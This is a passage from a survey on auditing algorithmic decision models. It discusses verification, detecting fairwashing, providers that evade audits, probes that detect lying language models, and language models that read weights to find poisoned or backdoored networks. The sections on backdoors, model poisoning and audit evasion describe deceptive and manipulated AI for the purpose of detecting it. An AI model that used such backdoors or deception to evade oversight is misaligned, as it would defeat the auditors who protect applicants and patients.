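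The leading tools combine the two approaches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. The competition's networks range from the 300-unit aircraft system to VGGNet16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million weights. The tools attempted particular questions about each network within a time limit, so VGGNet16's inclusion does not show that they can prove an arbitrary property of a network that large.

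The 2026 competition also introduced a new format for stating properties. Unlike the old one, it can describe several runs of the same network, which a search for incoherent pairs requires. Large language models, with billions of weights, are far larger than the networks in these demonstrations, but a proof covering every possible applicant is a realistic demand for a small credit model. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, similarly expect that a complete verifier could prove that a 433-parameter medical network follows its written protocol or find a case where it does not, though they did not run one.

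An auditor can check a verifier's report of an incoherent pair by running both inputs through the lender's own program. If the verifier reports that no such pair exists, she has to trust that it made no mistake. The competition penalizes such mistakes heavily, deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one. Running a second, independent verifier is a sensible precaution.

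Rounding can also cause trouble, because verifiers generally reason about exact numbers, while computers round at every step. A case extremely close to the threshold can therefore be decided either way. Under the competition's earlier rules, one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation, and both could count as correct, so Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules. The effect of rounding is negligible for most lending decisions, but it can be severe when a provider runs the network at lower precision. Nusrat and Nusrat had a language model repair faulty networks by editing their weights, and some of the repaired networks worked normally until the researchers switched to 16-bit arithmetic. The very large weights in the repairs then produced numbers too big for the format, and most of these networks gave every case the same decision. An auditor should therefore test the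 network in the arithmetic that the provider uses for customers.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, to argue that reviewing code is futile because nobody can determine what a program does. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as deciding cases by group membership. For any such property, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether the program has it.

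The reason is that programs can run forever. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. For any program P, we can build a lending program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, approves applicants with a = 0 and refuses those with a = 1. If P never finishes, the lending program makes no decisions and so has no incoherent pairs. A procedure that could detect incoherent pairs in every program could therefore also determine whether any program P finishes, which is impossible.

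The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. Engineers have used proofs to ensure that guidance software for aircraft and spacecraft does not crash, and researchers have verified entire operating systems. Kroll and colleagues overstate the limit when they call any analysis of an existing program "inherently and fundamentally incomplete" and conclude that observers can be certain of a property only if the system was designed to guarantee it. The three-line lending program was not designed for review, yet its treatment of the two groups is certain. They describe the theorem more accurately when they add that testing can often establish facts about specific programs. Kroll later argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

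A neural network of fixed size is also much simpler than a general program because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input and then stops. If it uses ReLUs, it has a finite number of on-off patterns, so a complete verifier will reach an answer given enough time. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem does not address.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain training methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a model hidden behaviour that no examiner can detect in a reasonable time, even with the complete weights and training data. The proof doesn't rule out detection by exhaustive search, which could take longer than anyone can wait, so it is compatible with complete verifiers. But an auditor who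 has looked through the weights of a large model and found nothing suspicious cannot certify that the model has no hidden behaviour.

### Why the search misses proxies

Even a correct proof that a model ignores group membership does not rule out proxies, such as the postcode in the earlier example. Suppose the lender replaces the variable a with the applicant's district p, which is 0 or 1, so the score becomes relu(x) − 3·relu(p + x/10 − 1). Suppose also that 90% of group 1 live in district 1, compared with 10% of group 0. Among people with an income of 5, the lender now refuses 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. A verifier will still correctly report no incoherent pairs.

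The search misses the proxy because it treats district as a permitted feature, so it gives both copies of the network the same district value. People in different groups usually live in different districts, but the weights contain no information about who lives where.

If the auditor suspects the district, she can add it to the forbidden features and repeat the search, which will immediately find pairs. This works for a proxy somebody has thought to name, but a model can combine many features that each reveal little. Kroll and colleagues note that extra weight on one postcode, gender and birth month could single out individual taxpayers. If the auditor instead forbids everything correlated with group membership, she will probably have to forbid income too, and the lender will have nothing left to base its decisions on.

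To find proxies that nobody has named, the auditor needs data about real applicants, including their group membership. She can then compare the groups' refusal rates among people with similar incomes, or train a separate model to predict group membership from the permitted features. If that model predicts well, the lender's model has enough information to treat the groups differently. To test whether it uses that information, she can check how strongly its scores follow the predicted group membership among people who are otherwise alike.

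The auditor may still disagree with the lender about what counts as a proxy. For example, a borrower's district may stand in for a sensitive feature but also predict falling house prices, which the lender may call a legitimate reason to use it. Kroll and colleagues observe that it is easy to write a software rule requiring blindness to a sensitive feature, but harder to write one for non-discrimination in general. A verifier can check only the rules it is given, so it cannot settle this disagreement until someone specifies what counts as discrimination.

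Proxies can also arise without any intention to deceive. Nusrat and Nusrat cite chest X-ray classifiers that learned to recognise a metal marker placed on the patient instead of signs of disease. Training reinforces any feature that helps predict the outcomes in the data. If a lender removes group membership from its data and trains a model on its own past decisions, the model may reconstruct the old pattern from other features, and the code will look the same whether or not it does.

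### Whether providers should publish their code

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. They are responding mainly to legal scholars who want automated decisions to be transparent to the public.

They argue that disclosure is not sufficient because most people can't read code and even experts often misjudge what it will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it arrived at, as with the lender's three lines. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so the published version is out of date before anyone has studied it. And even a person who reads the published rule needs other kinds of evidence to establish whether the provider applied it in her case.

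A provider can prove particular facts about a system without disclosing it. For example, it can use cryptographic methods to show that it fixed its rule before it saw the applicants and applied the same rule to all of them. There are sometimes good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the signs of fraud that a tax authority looks for would help cheats avoid them, and disclosing a bank's records would expose other people's finances.

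This is a convincing argument against relying on publication, but a much weaker one against showing the code to auditors. A confidential review avoids most of the harm to privacy and trade secrets, and an auditor can ask for the weights, logs and settings that a published program would leave out. Kroll and colleagues themselves rank black-box testing as the least powerful way to examine a system and say testers do better when they can see its design.

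Their main recommendation is to build systems for review from the start. The lender would keep the seeds, software versions and reference populations behind each explanation, and choose a network small enough for a verifier to handle. It could also have the program delete group membership, and any field computed from it, before the data reach the network. An auditor could then prove from the code alone that the network cannot use those fields, whatever weights retraining produces.

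## Experiments on detecting manipulation in decision models

A lender that had built its system for review would give an auditor most of what she needs. Most auditors have less, so researchers have tested how well auditors can detect manipulation using outputs, a partial view of the model, or their own data. The first detectors looked for traces of manipulation in the explanations.

### Comparing an explanation with the model it explains

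Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues introduced FRAUD-Detect in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022) and describe it as the first method for detecting fairwashing. It tests explanations of a whole model. The lender keeps its decision model secret and gives the auditor a simpler model that imitates it, such as a short decision tree. If the simple model treats two groups alike and the decision model does not, the explanation hides discrimination. The auditor doesn't need access to the decision model, because customers who suspect discrimination give her their data and the decisions they received, and she runs the same data through the simple model.

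A difference in fairness between the two models does not prove manipulation, because an honest simple model makes mistakes that can shrink the gap between groups. Suppose the decision model approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the simple model approves 90% of the people the decision model approved and 10% of those it refused, in both groups, it approves 58% of group 0 and 42% of group 1, and the gap falls to 16 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues show that, in general, a gap of Δ shrinks to Δ(T − F), where T is the share of people approved by the decision model whom the simple model also approves, and F is the share of those refused whom it approves. The formula assumes that T and F are the same in both groups.

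To close the gap completely, the lender has to make the simple model err toward refusal in group 0 and toward approval in group 1. In group 0, the simple model might approve 80% of the people the decision model approved and 5% of those it refused. In group 1, it might approve 95% and 20%. It would then approve exactly half of each group, and its overall agreement with the decision model would fall only from 90% to 86%.

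FRAUD-Detect therefore compares the errors in the two groups. For each group, it lists four rates: T, F, 1 − F and 1 − T. It then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the rates for group 0 and the qᵢ those for group 1. In the example, D is 0 for the honest simple model and about 0.23 for the manipulated one. The auditor reports fairwashing if D exceeds a threshold she has chosen.

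The researchers tested the method on three public datasets: COMPAS (reoffending), Adult (income) and a bank marketing dataset. They trained four types of decision model and explained each with decision trees and with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. D rose as the manipulation became stronger. For decision trees that imitated one of the COMPAS models, halving the apparent gap quadrupled D.

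The paper also considers a lender that knows about the test and shrinks the gap in its explanation while keeping D below the threshold. One COMPAS model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the lender could pass with an explanation that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points. Even at the stricter setting, this lender could hide half of the discrimination, though the paper calls the detector robust. An auditor who lowers the threshold further will falsely accuse more lenders whose simple models happen to fit one group better than the other.

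According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), this weakness exists because all of the auditor's evidence comes from the provider's own models, so the provider can work out the test result in advance.

### Abnormal behaviour on artificial inputs

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer present CAD-Detect, a detector for models altered to mislead LIME and SHAP. Such models treat real applicants differently from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. CAD-Detect compares each output with the outputs for similar known cases and gives it an abnormality score, which measures how unusual the output is for its input. If the lender's model refuses real applicants from group 1 with incomes around 5 but approves similar artificial ones, those approvals will get high scores. The auditor compares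 the scores for real and artificial inputs and reports manipulation if they differ too much.

Carmichael and Scheirer report that the method detected such manipulation on real-world data for both LIME and SHAP, and that a companion method, CAD-Defend, reduced the manipulation's effect on the explanations. The auditor only needs to query the model. However, honest models can also behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, so she again has to choose a threshold and accept some errors. The method also can't detect a provider who misleads people by choosing a convenient reference population or model, because neither choice makes the model behave abnormally.

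### Checking the answers against independent data

CAD-Detect assumes that the provider runs the same model for the auditor as for its customers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues later dropped this assumption in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). They study a provider that answers every audit question truthfully, then switches to another model that gives the same answers to those questions. The auditor can't detect the switch by repeating her questions.

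Suppose there are 1,000 possible applicants in each of two groups. The auditor asks about 500 from each group and finds that the lender approves half of them in each. The lender then switches to a model that keeps those answers but approves everyone else in group 0 and refuses everyone else in group 1, so the approval rates become 75% and 25%. A sufficiently flexible model allows this whichever 500 applicants the auditor picks. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the provider's models can fit any pattern of decisions, no strategy for choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. In their experiments on common types of model, the more flexible ones were also harder to audit robustly.

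An auditor who sees only outputs can still gain an advantage by using information the provider lacks. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor a private set of cases with known answers, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid. They assume that the provider recognises all the audit questions and changes just enough of its answers to look fair. The auditor counts how many answers contradict the known outcomes and reports manipulation if there are too many. The set has to stay private because a provider that knew it could choose answers that looked both fair and accurate.

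Suppose the audit covers 500 people from each group, and the lender would honestly approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Turning 100 refusals in the second group into approvals closes the gap. If 80 of these changes create an error and 20 correct one, the lender's error rate rises by six percentage points, for example from 12% to 18%. The lender would still pass an audit that tolerates a 20% error rate because repayment is hard to predict.

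The paper derives a formula for the chance of catching such a provider. Let n be the number of audit cases, δ the distance between the known outcomes and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers, and τ the greatest distance from the known outcomes that the auditor tolerates. With r = δ/τ, the probability of detection is

P = 1 − (1/Wₙ) · [ ∫₀^arccos(r) sinⁿθ dθ + r(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2) ],

where Wₙ is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The published version has a minus sign before the last term. That must be an error, since it gives a "probability" of 1.25 for n = 3 and r = 0.5, and the geometry of the proof requires a plus. With the plus sign, the result is 0.125. For r = 0.1, the auditor catches the provider about 20% of the time with 100 cases and about 74% of the time with 400. If the known outcomes are themselves perfectly fair, r is 0 and she never catches it, because making the answers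 fairer does not move them away from the truth.

These percentages are probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that the provider's honest model is equally likely to be anywhere within the auditor's tolerance. With 100 cases, half of that space lies within 0.7% of the outer limit, so under this assumption most honest models are so close to the limit that even a small change would expose them. A provider with a more accurate model can change it more without being detected.

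Experiments confirm that providers can hide substantial unfairness from auditors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested for differences by race in US census data on employment and by gender in photographs of celebrities. They applied four standard methods of making models fairer, but only to the answers given to the auditor. The provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, often nearly all of the unfairness. They then set the auditor's tolerance to the error rate of the best model they could train and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognise smiles, the amount the provider could hide fell towards zero. In the other three settings, some unfairness stayed hidden however large the audit was. Smiles are easy to recognise, so the auditor can insist on accurate answers, but lending is probably closer to the harder settings.

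### Comparing two sources

An auditor can also compare the answers she gets through the official audit channel with those ordinary customers get. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, work out how to do this when the two sources don't match exactly. For example, an audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public application form has only a name. The auditor can guess gender from the name, but she will sometimes guess wrong and find mismatches even if the provider is honest.

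The auditor estimates how many mismatches honest errors would produce. If the matching method is right with probability p, an honest provider produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − p. If the provider falsifies a share γ of the answers, the rate rises to γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p). The auditor reports manipulation when there are more mismatches than honest errors would likely produce, with a 5% risk of a false accusation.

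The researchers simulated this on the Adult dataset. Their model approved women at 24% of the rate for men, far below the 80% that the auditor required. To pass, the simulated provider had to turn 32% of the women's refusals into approvals. The auditor guessed gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. The researchers report that the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation by checking 127 cases out of a total budget of 750 queries.

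That detection rate does not follow from the paper's formula. With these inputs, an honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 cases and the manipulative one about 43. The threshold is around 12, so detection should be almost certain. The paper also describes a setting that detects manipulation every time with about 340 checks, but the stated share of the budget, 90% of 750, would be 675. The approach is sound, but an auditor should recalculate the numbers before using them to plan an audit.

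The auditor must also measure the accuracy of her matching method without the lender's help. If the lender persuaded her that names reveal gender only 66% of the time, she would expect 43 mismatches and see nothing wrong. And she has to collect the public answers without being recognised, or the lender could falsify those as well.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access to the model, more queries and more computing power. In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers to carry out one audit task. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer or, for a language model, word probabilities. Further levels added the intermediate results from the network's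 hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers varied the number of queries and the size of the probe separately.

| Task | Models audited | Data available | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Recognise a falsified answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
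| Recognise a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The researchers trained and tested each combination 64 times. They treat the results as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, because other methods might do better with the same resources. But their main charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probe look better than it typically performed.

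More access made little difference to estimates of the gap between groups. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor already sees those outputs.

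Data and access are less separate in practice than in this experiment, because an auditor who holds the weights can run as many queries as she wants on her own computer. If she compares approval rates between the groups, 100 queries split evenly between them give a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. With 10,000 queries, that maximum falls to 1 point.

### Recognising falsified answers

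In the manipulation task, the provider received a query about one case and sometimes returned the model's response to another. It chose substitute cases that resembled the original, and for which the model's confidence was similar, but that reversed the decision. The task therefore concerns falsified answers, not misleading explanations. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs and artificial training data.

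Results are reported as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. With only the model's predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. A bare "approve" or "refuse" could be an honest answer to almost any query unless the auditor already knows how the model decides.

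Averaged across all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details of the substituted case that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but increasing probe size beyond the smallest sizes rarely helped.

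Adding these gains gives an average AUROC of about 0.69 with all the layers, which would be a poor basis for an accusation. But Goyal and colleagues were testing a careful provider, one that picked substitutes to match the model's confidence. When they let the provider pick substitutes without matching confidence, the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

The experiment measures what an auditor can detect when the provider sends her intermediate results but keeps the model. The provider computed the hidden layers and passed them to the probe, which never had the weights. The finding that detection was only slightly better than chance therefore does not apply to auditors with full access. An auditor with the weights could run the original query herself, compare the results, and immediately spot every substitution that reversed a decision.

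### Recognising lies by language models

The lie-detection task used four openly available language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training conversations, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

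Here a single hidden layer provided most of the gain. Adding the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not fully make up for leaving out the hidden layer. The AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With the text of the reply alone, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma.

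Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, the model claimed not to know something after a user revealed a harmful purpose. In the second, it picked a different answer under pressure than it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it contradicted its own established description of itself. With all the data and full access, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on the new kinds. For answers changed under pressure, the probes did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

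More training data often reduced performance on new kinds of lies, which held steady up to about 560 conversations and then declined, even as performance on the familiar kind kept improving. More access also reduced performance on some kinds of lies. The researchers suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie she is looking for, so the 0.67 is a better guide to her chances than the 0.99. But the 0.67 is an average over only three other kinds of lies, and it comes from a benchmark, not from models in use.

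### Editing or choosing the model

A provider doesn't have to falsify answers if it can get a model that gives the answers it wants. Chou and colleagues study two ways to get such a model. In what they call hard manipulation, the provider trains a model normally and then edits its parameters. In soft manipulation, it trains many models in ordinary ways and keeps the one that suits it. Either method could help a lender in a dispute with one applicant, where the lender needs a model that rejects her application and performs as well overall as any other.

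The editing experiments used four datasets: German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and HELOC, which contains about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. Performance was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. An edited model's score could differ by at most 1% from that of a well-tuned reference model. Within that limit, editing could reverse the decision for any individual in the validation data (the cases set aside for checking performance), with one exception in the Adult dataset. Each edit left the predictions for everyone else in the training and validation data unchanged.

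The performance check fails because a single person hardly affects an average. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.2 on 2,000 people. If one of them did not repay, raising her prediction from 0.4 to 0.6 increases her squared error from 0.16 to 0.36, but the average rises by only 0.0001, well below 1% of the score (0.002). More extreme changes are harder to hide in a small dataset. The researchers could push predictions as far as 0.9 or 0.1 for 99.9% of people in HELOC and Adult, but for only 30% in German Credit. The German Credit validation set has 200 people, so each one counts ten times as much as in a set of 2,000.

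Choosing among honestly trained models had smaller effects but could still reverse a large share of decisions on all four datasets. Requiring the provider to report several measures of performance reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Editing and selective choice could also change a conclusion drawn from many predictions. In a study of California wildfires, either method could completely reverse the estimated effect of climate change.

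One proposed remedy is to have each side in a dispute submit a model and then reconcile the two models. Chou and colleagues tested an existing algorithm, Reconcile, which finds groups of cases where two models disagree and corrects the one further from the observed outcomes. It settled most disagreements. But when one side had chosen its model to get a particular result, the algorithm favoured that side more often than when the model was chosen at random.

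Whether an auditor can discover either practice depends on what the provider has to disclose. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Convenient choice among honestly trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| The ability to query the model | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Training data and code | Exposed | Not exposed |
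| A plan registered in advance | Exposed | Exposed |

The table is based on an argument rather than tests with auditors. The argument assumes that providers avoid outright lies because the penalties are severe. A provider that hands over false code or a doctored dataset could still get an edited model past the auditor. "Not exposed" means only that queries do not reveal that someone edited the parameters. Queries can still reveal an incoherent pair if the edited model uses group membership.

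Auditors can detect edited parameters by retraining the model from the disclosed data and code. But if the developer trained several models and chose the most convenient one, retraining reproduces that model exactly and does not reveal the choice. Cryptographic proof that a training run took place does not reveal it either, because the proof does not cover the other runs.

Pre-registration requires the provider to commit to a search plan before seeing the results. The plan might list the types of model, the settings to try, and the rule for choosing the final model. If the provider presents a model the plan could not have produced, the auditor knows something is wrong.

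The plan has to be specific, because one that allows any "standard model search" would permit the same selective choice as before. Even with a specific plan, the lender could run the search in private, find the model it wants, and only then register a plan that leads to it. An auditor can make this much harder by supplying the random seed herself after the lender has filed the plan, or by requiring the lender to train the model on data that did not exist when it filed. If the dispute is over a past decision, it is too late to register a plan. Of the remedies Chou and colleagues recommend, the best protection in such cases is a public commitment to a numbered version of the model, made before anyone knew which applicants would complain.

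## Experiments in which auditors read code or weights

Auditors who receive a provider's model file still have to interpret it. They can solve the lender's tiny network on paper, but people can learn little from reading thousands of numbers. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could tell which game a small network played just by reading its weights as text. They suggested that such models might find hidden problems in other models without running them. Several groups tested this within days.

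### Finding a poisoned language model

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra the weights of two small language models with 190 million weights each, told it that one was poisoned and asked which. Astra could open and write files but could not run code, so it could not run the models. Throughout the poisoned model's training, the researchers had mixed in examples that taught it to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

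Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs and gave the same evidence each time. A few tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, hardly ever occur in normal writing. The clean model had learned nothing about them, so their weights still looked like random starting values, but in the poisoned model those weights had changed. Astra wrongly concluded that these tokens triggered the attack. The gibberish contained tokens from the whole vocabulary, including the rare ones, and probably caused the change.

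All 10 runs used the same pair of models, so the result does not show how many other poisoned models Astra would find. The two models also came from separate training runs, which gave Astra more differences to notice. When the researchers poisoned a copy of the clean model with some extra training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. Astra mostly reported that this model had learned to stop writing early, which was also wrong. It never found the keyword in either poisoned model.

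Goworek and colleagues then tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Two were harmless (one made the model talk as if to a child, the other made it gloomy) and two were malicious (one made it lie, the other made it run a scam). Given one of each kind, Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but the cases reused the same four adapters, so they are weaker evidence than 32 independent cases. When the bad behaviour appeared only after a keyword, Astra was right in 30 of 64 cases, which is no better than chance. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with openly available weights, identified the model that had been poisoned throughout training in 23 of the 28 runs it finished, but did no better than chance at identifying the malicious adapters.

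These tests are easier than a real audit because Astra knew that one of the two models was bad and could choose whichever looked stranger. An auditor usually has a single model and does not know whether anything is wrong with it. A forced choice between two models also does not measure the false-alarm rate.

### Reading the edges and guessing the rest

Astra made similar mistakes with simpler networks. Goworek and colleagues repeated the original test with networks that play video games on a 10 × 10 grid, and Astra named every game. But each weight in the first layer of these networks belongs to one square and one type of object, so even a simple heat map shows a person where the paddle or the maze is. The researchers then trained networks on three games they chose themselves. Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. For Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes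 and named the game, but described the player as catching moles by stepping on them.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which examined image classifiers with about 125,000 weights without using tools. Claude made some accurate small calculations, such as inferring that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It also noticed that another network's outputs fell into two groups, which were the vehicles and animals in CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of photographs. When Ahmed moved the vehicles to different output positions, Claude still found the group but labelled its members in the dataset's usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one that recognised animals. Most of these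 results come from single runs.

This is a serious weakness in an auditor of explanations. A language model with a prior assumption that credit networks base decisions on income might describe the lender's network that way, and the description would sound as plausible as the lender's own letter.

Language models read a network much better when somebody has designed it to follow a clear plan. Astra had written its own network for the game Breakout, using only 815 of the 20,486 available weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate it into ordinary programs. Both models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Ordinary training uses nearly all the weights and produces no such plan, so this success is weak evidence about the networks most providers use.

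### A language model trained to read weights

Astra and Claude are general-purpose models, but Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights specifically to examine tiny language models with about 2,000. They first taught it to calculate the output of part of such a network. Its accuracy stuck at 45%, which it could reach from the network's input alone, ignoring the weights. Accuracy on whole networks rose to 99% when ordinary code organised the calculation into steps and the language model handled one set of multiplications at a time.

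For auditing, they trained a model to answer questions about roughly 4,400 networks with harmless defects, then tested it on networks with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. None of the training networks had backdoors. The table compares the model's AUROC with that of a simple statistic calculated from the weights that carry information between positions in the text.

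| Backdoor | Trained language model | Weight statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the text | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, built to evade weight statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same, but much weaker | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the end of the text | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The statistic did slightly better than the language model on the backdoor it suited but was close to useless on the last two. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would be better off with the language model, but it raises many false alarms. In a separate test on the simplest backdoor, the model caught 94% of the affected networks and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 networks had such a backdoor, the model would catch about nine and flag 198 clean networks.

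### Audits of clinical networks

Three studies of medical models compare language models with simple scripts. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 a written four-rule protocol and the weights of small networks that decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan needs a human check. Some networks had learned to ignore a rule, some applied a radiation limit incorrectly, and three had a hidden trigger.

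Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. For one network, they removed many recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. That network estimated this group's odds of death at about a fifth of what a network trained on correct records estimated. Astra's task was to identify the affected group.

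In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and planted a flaw in three copies of each. The flaw set one group's risk too low, reversed the effect of a risk factor, or added a sudden jump in risk. Astra audited all 32 models three times, with no indication of which ones had flaws.

| Study | What the auditor had | Planted flaws found | Models without a planted flaw | Simple scripts |
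|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusrat and Nusrat, radiotherapy | Weights and protocol, no tools | 16 of 18 networks | Of five, two cleared, one cleared tentatively, one wrongly accused, one left without a verdict | Testing against the protocol exposed all 18 |
| Liu and Yang, missing deaths | A calculator, with either the weights or queries only | 6 of 6 runs | False alarm in 1 of 6 runs | One search found the group but put the age limit at 70; another missed it |
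| Liu and Yang, stroke | A calculator and queries | 69 of 72 runs | At least one problem reported in 21 of 24 runs | A purpose-written script found all 24 |

The scripts had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew what kinds of flaw to look for. The stroke script also had a list of established risk factors, while Astra relied on its own medical knowledge. But the instructions to Astra named the same three kinds of problem, so the study does not show how well it would find a flaw of an unexpected kind. The radiotherapy study is a better test of that because Claude had no information about what types of flaw to expect. It found all 15 ignored rules and incorrect limits. Simple weight statistics, each chosen to suit one type of flaw, found the same 15.

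All three runs on each stroke model gave the same result for the planted flaw, so the 72 runs amount to 24 independent tests. Astra missed one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors, in all three runs, so repeating the audit would not have helped.

False alarms are a bigger problem than missed flaws in these studies. Nusrat and Nusrat consider the results on healthy networks more important than the detection rate, because an auditor that cannot recognise a healthy network cannot approve one. In the stroke study, Astra reported more problems per run in the clean models (17.3 on average) than in the flawed ones (10.0). A program checked 1,089 of Astra's reports against the models, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small jumps in risk, but 15% of all checked reports described something the program could not find in the model.

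The order of the reports helps only when there is a serious flaw. Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, but in 11 of the 24 runs on clean models, the program could not find even the first problem on the list. An auditor therefore has to check every accusation before making it, which is easy to do with further queries.

### Why calculation mattered more than the weights

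In a study of simulated patients, Liu and Yang gave the same language model, Astra, different kinds of access to neural networks. They planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as an interaction, where two laboratory values together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. When Astra had the weights as text and no tools, it found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but it found the interaction in only one of three runs at 3,457 weights. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. It did just as well when the weights were hidden and the calculator returned only the network's predictions.

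The arithmetic explains this. To measure an interaction between two inputs, an auditor can compare four predictions:

f(8, 8) − f(8, 2) − f(2, 8) + f(2, 2).

If the effects of the inputs add up, the result is 0. The same method works for income and group membership in the lender's network. The scores for incomes of 8 and 2 are 5.6 and 1.4 in group 1, and 8 and 2 in group 0. The result is 5.6 − 8 − 1.4 + 2 = −1.8, so extra income raises the score less in group 1. An auditor can discover this with four queries, without seeing the weights.

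Doing the same comparison by hand in a network with 3,457 weights takes more than 13,000 multiplications. When Astra failed, it had instead calculated how the risk changed around one typical patient and used the same slopes for everyone. The formula then gives 0 for every network, so it can't reveal any interaction.

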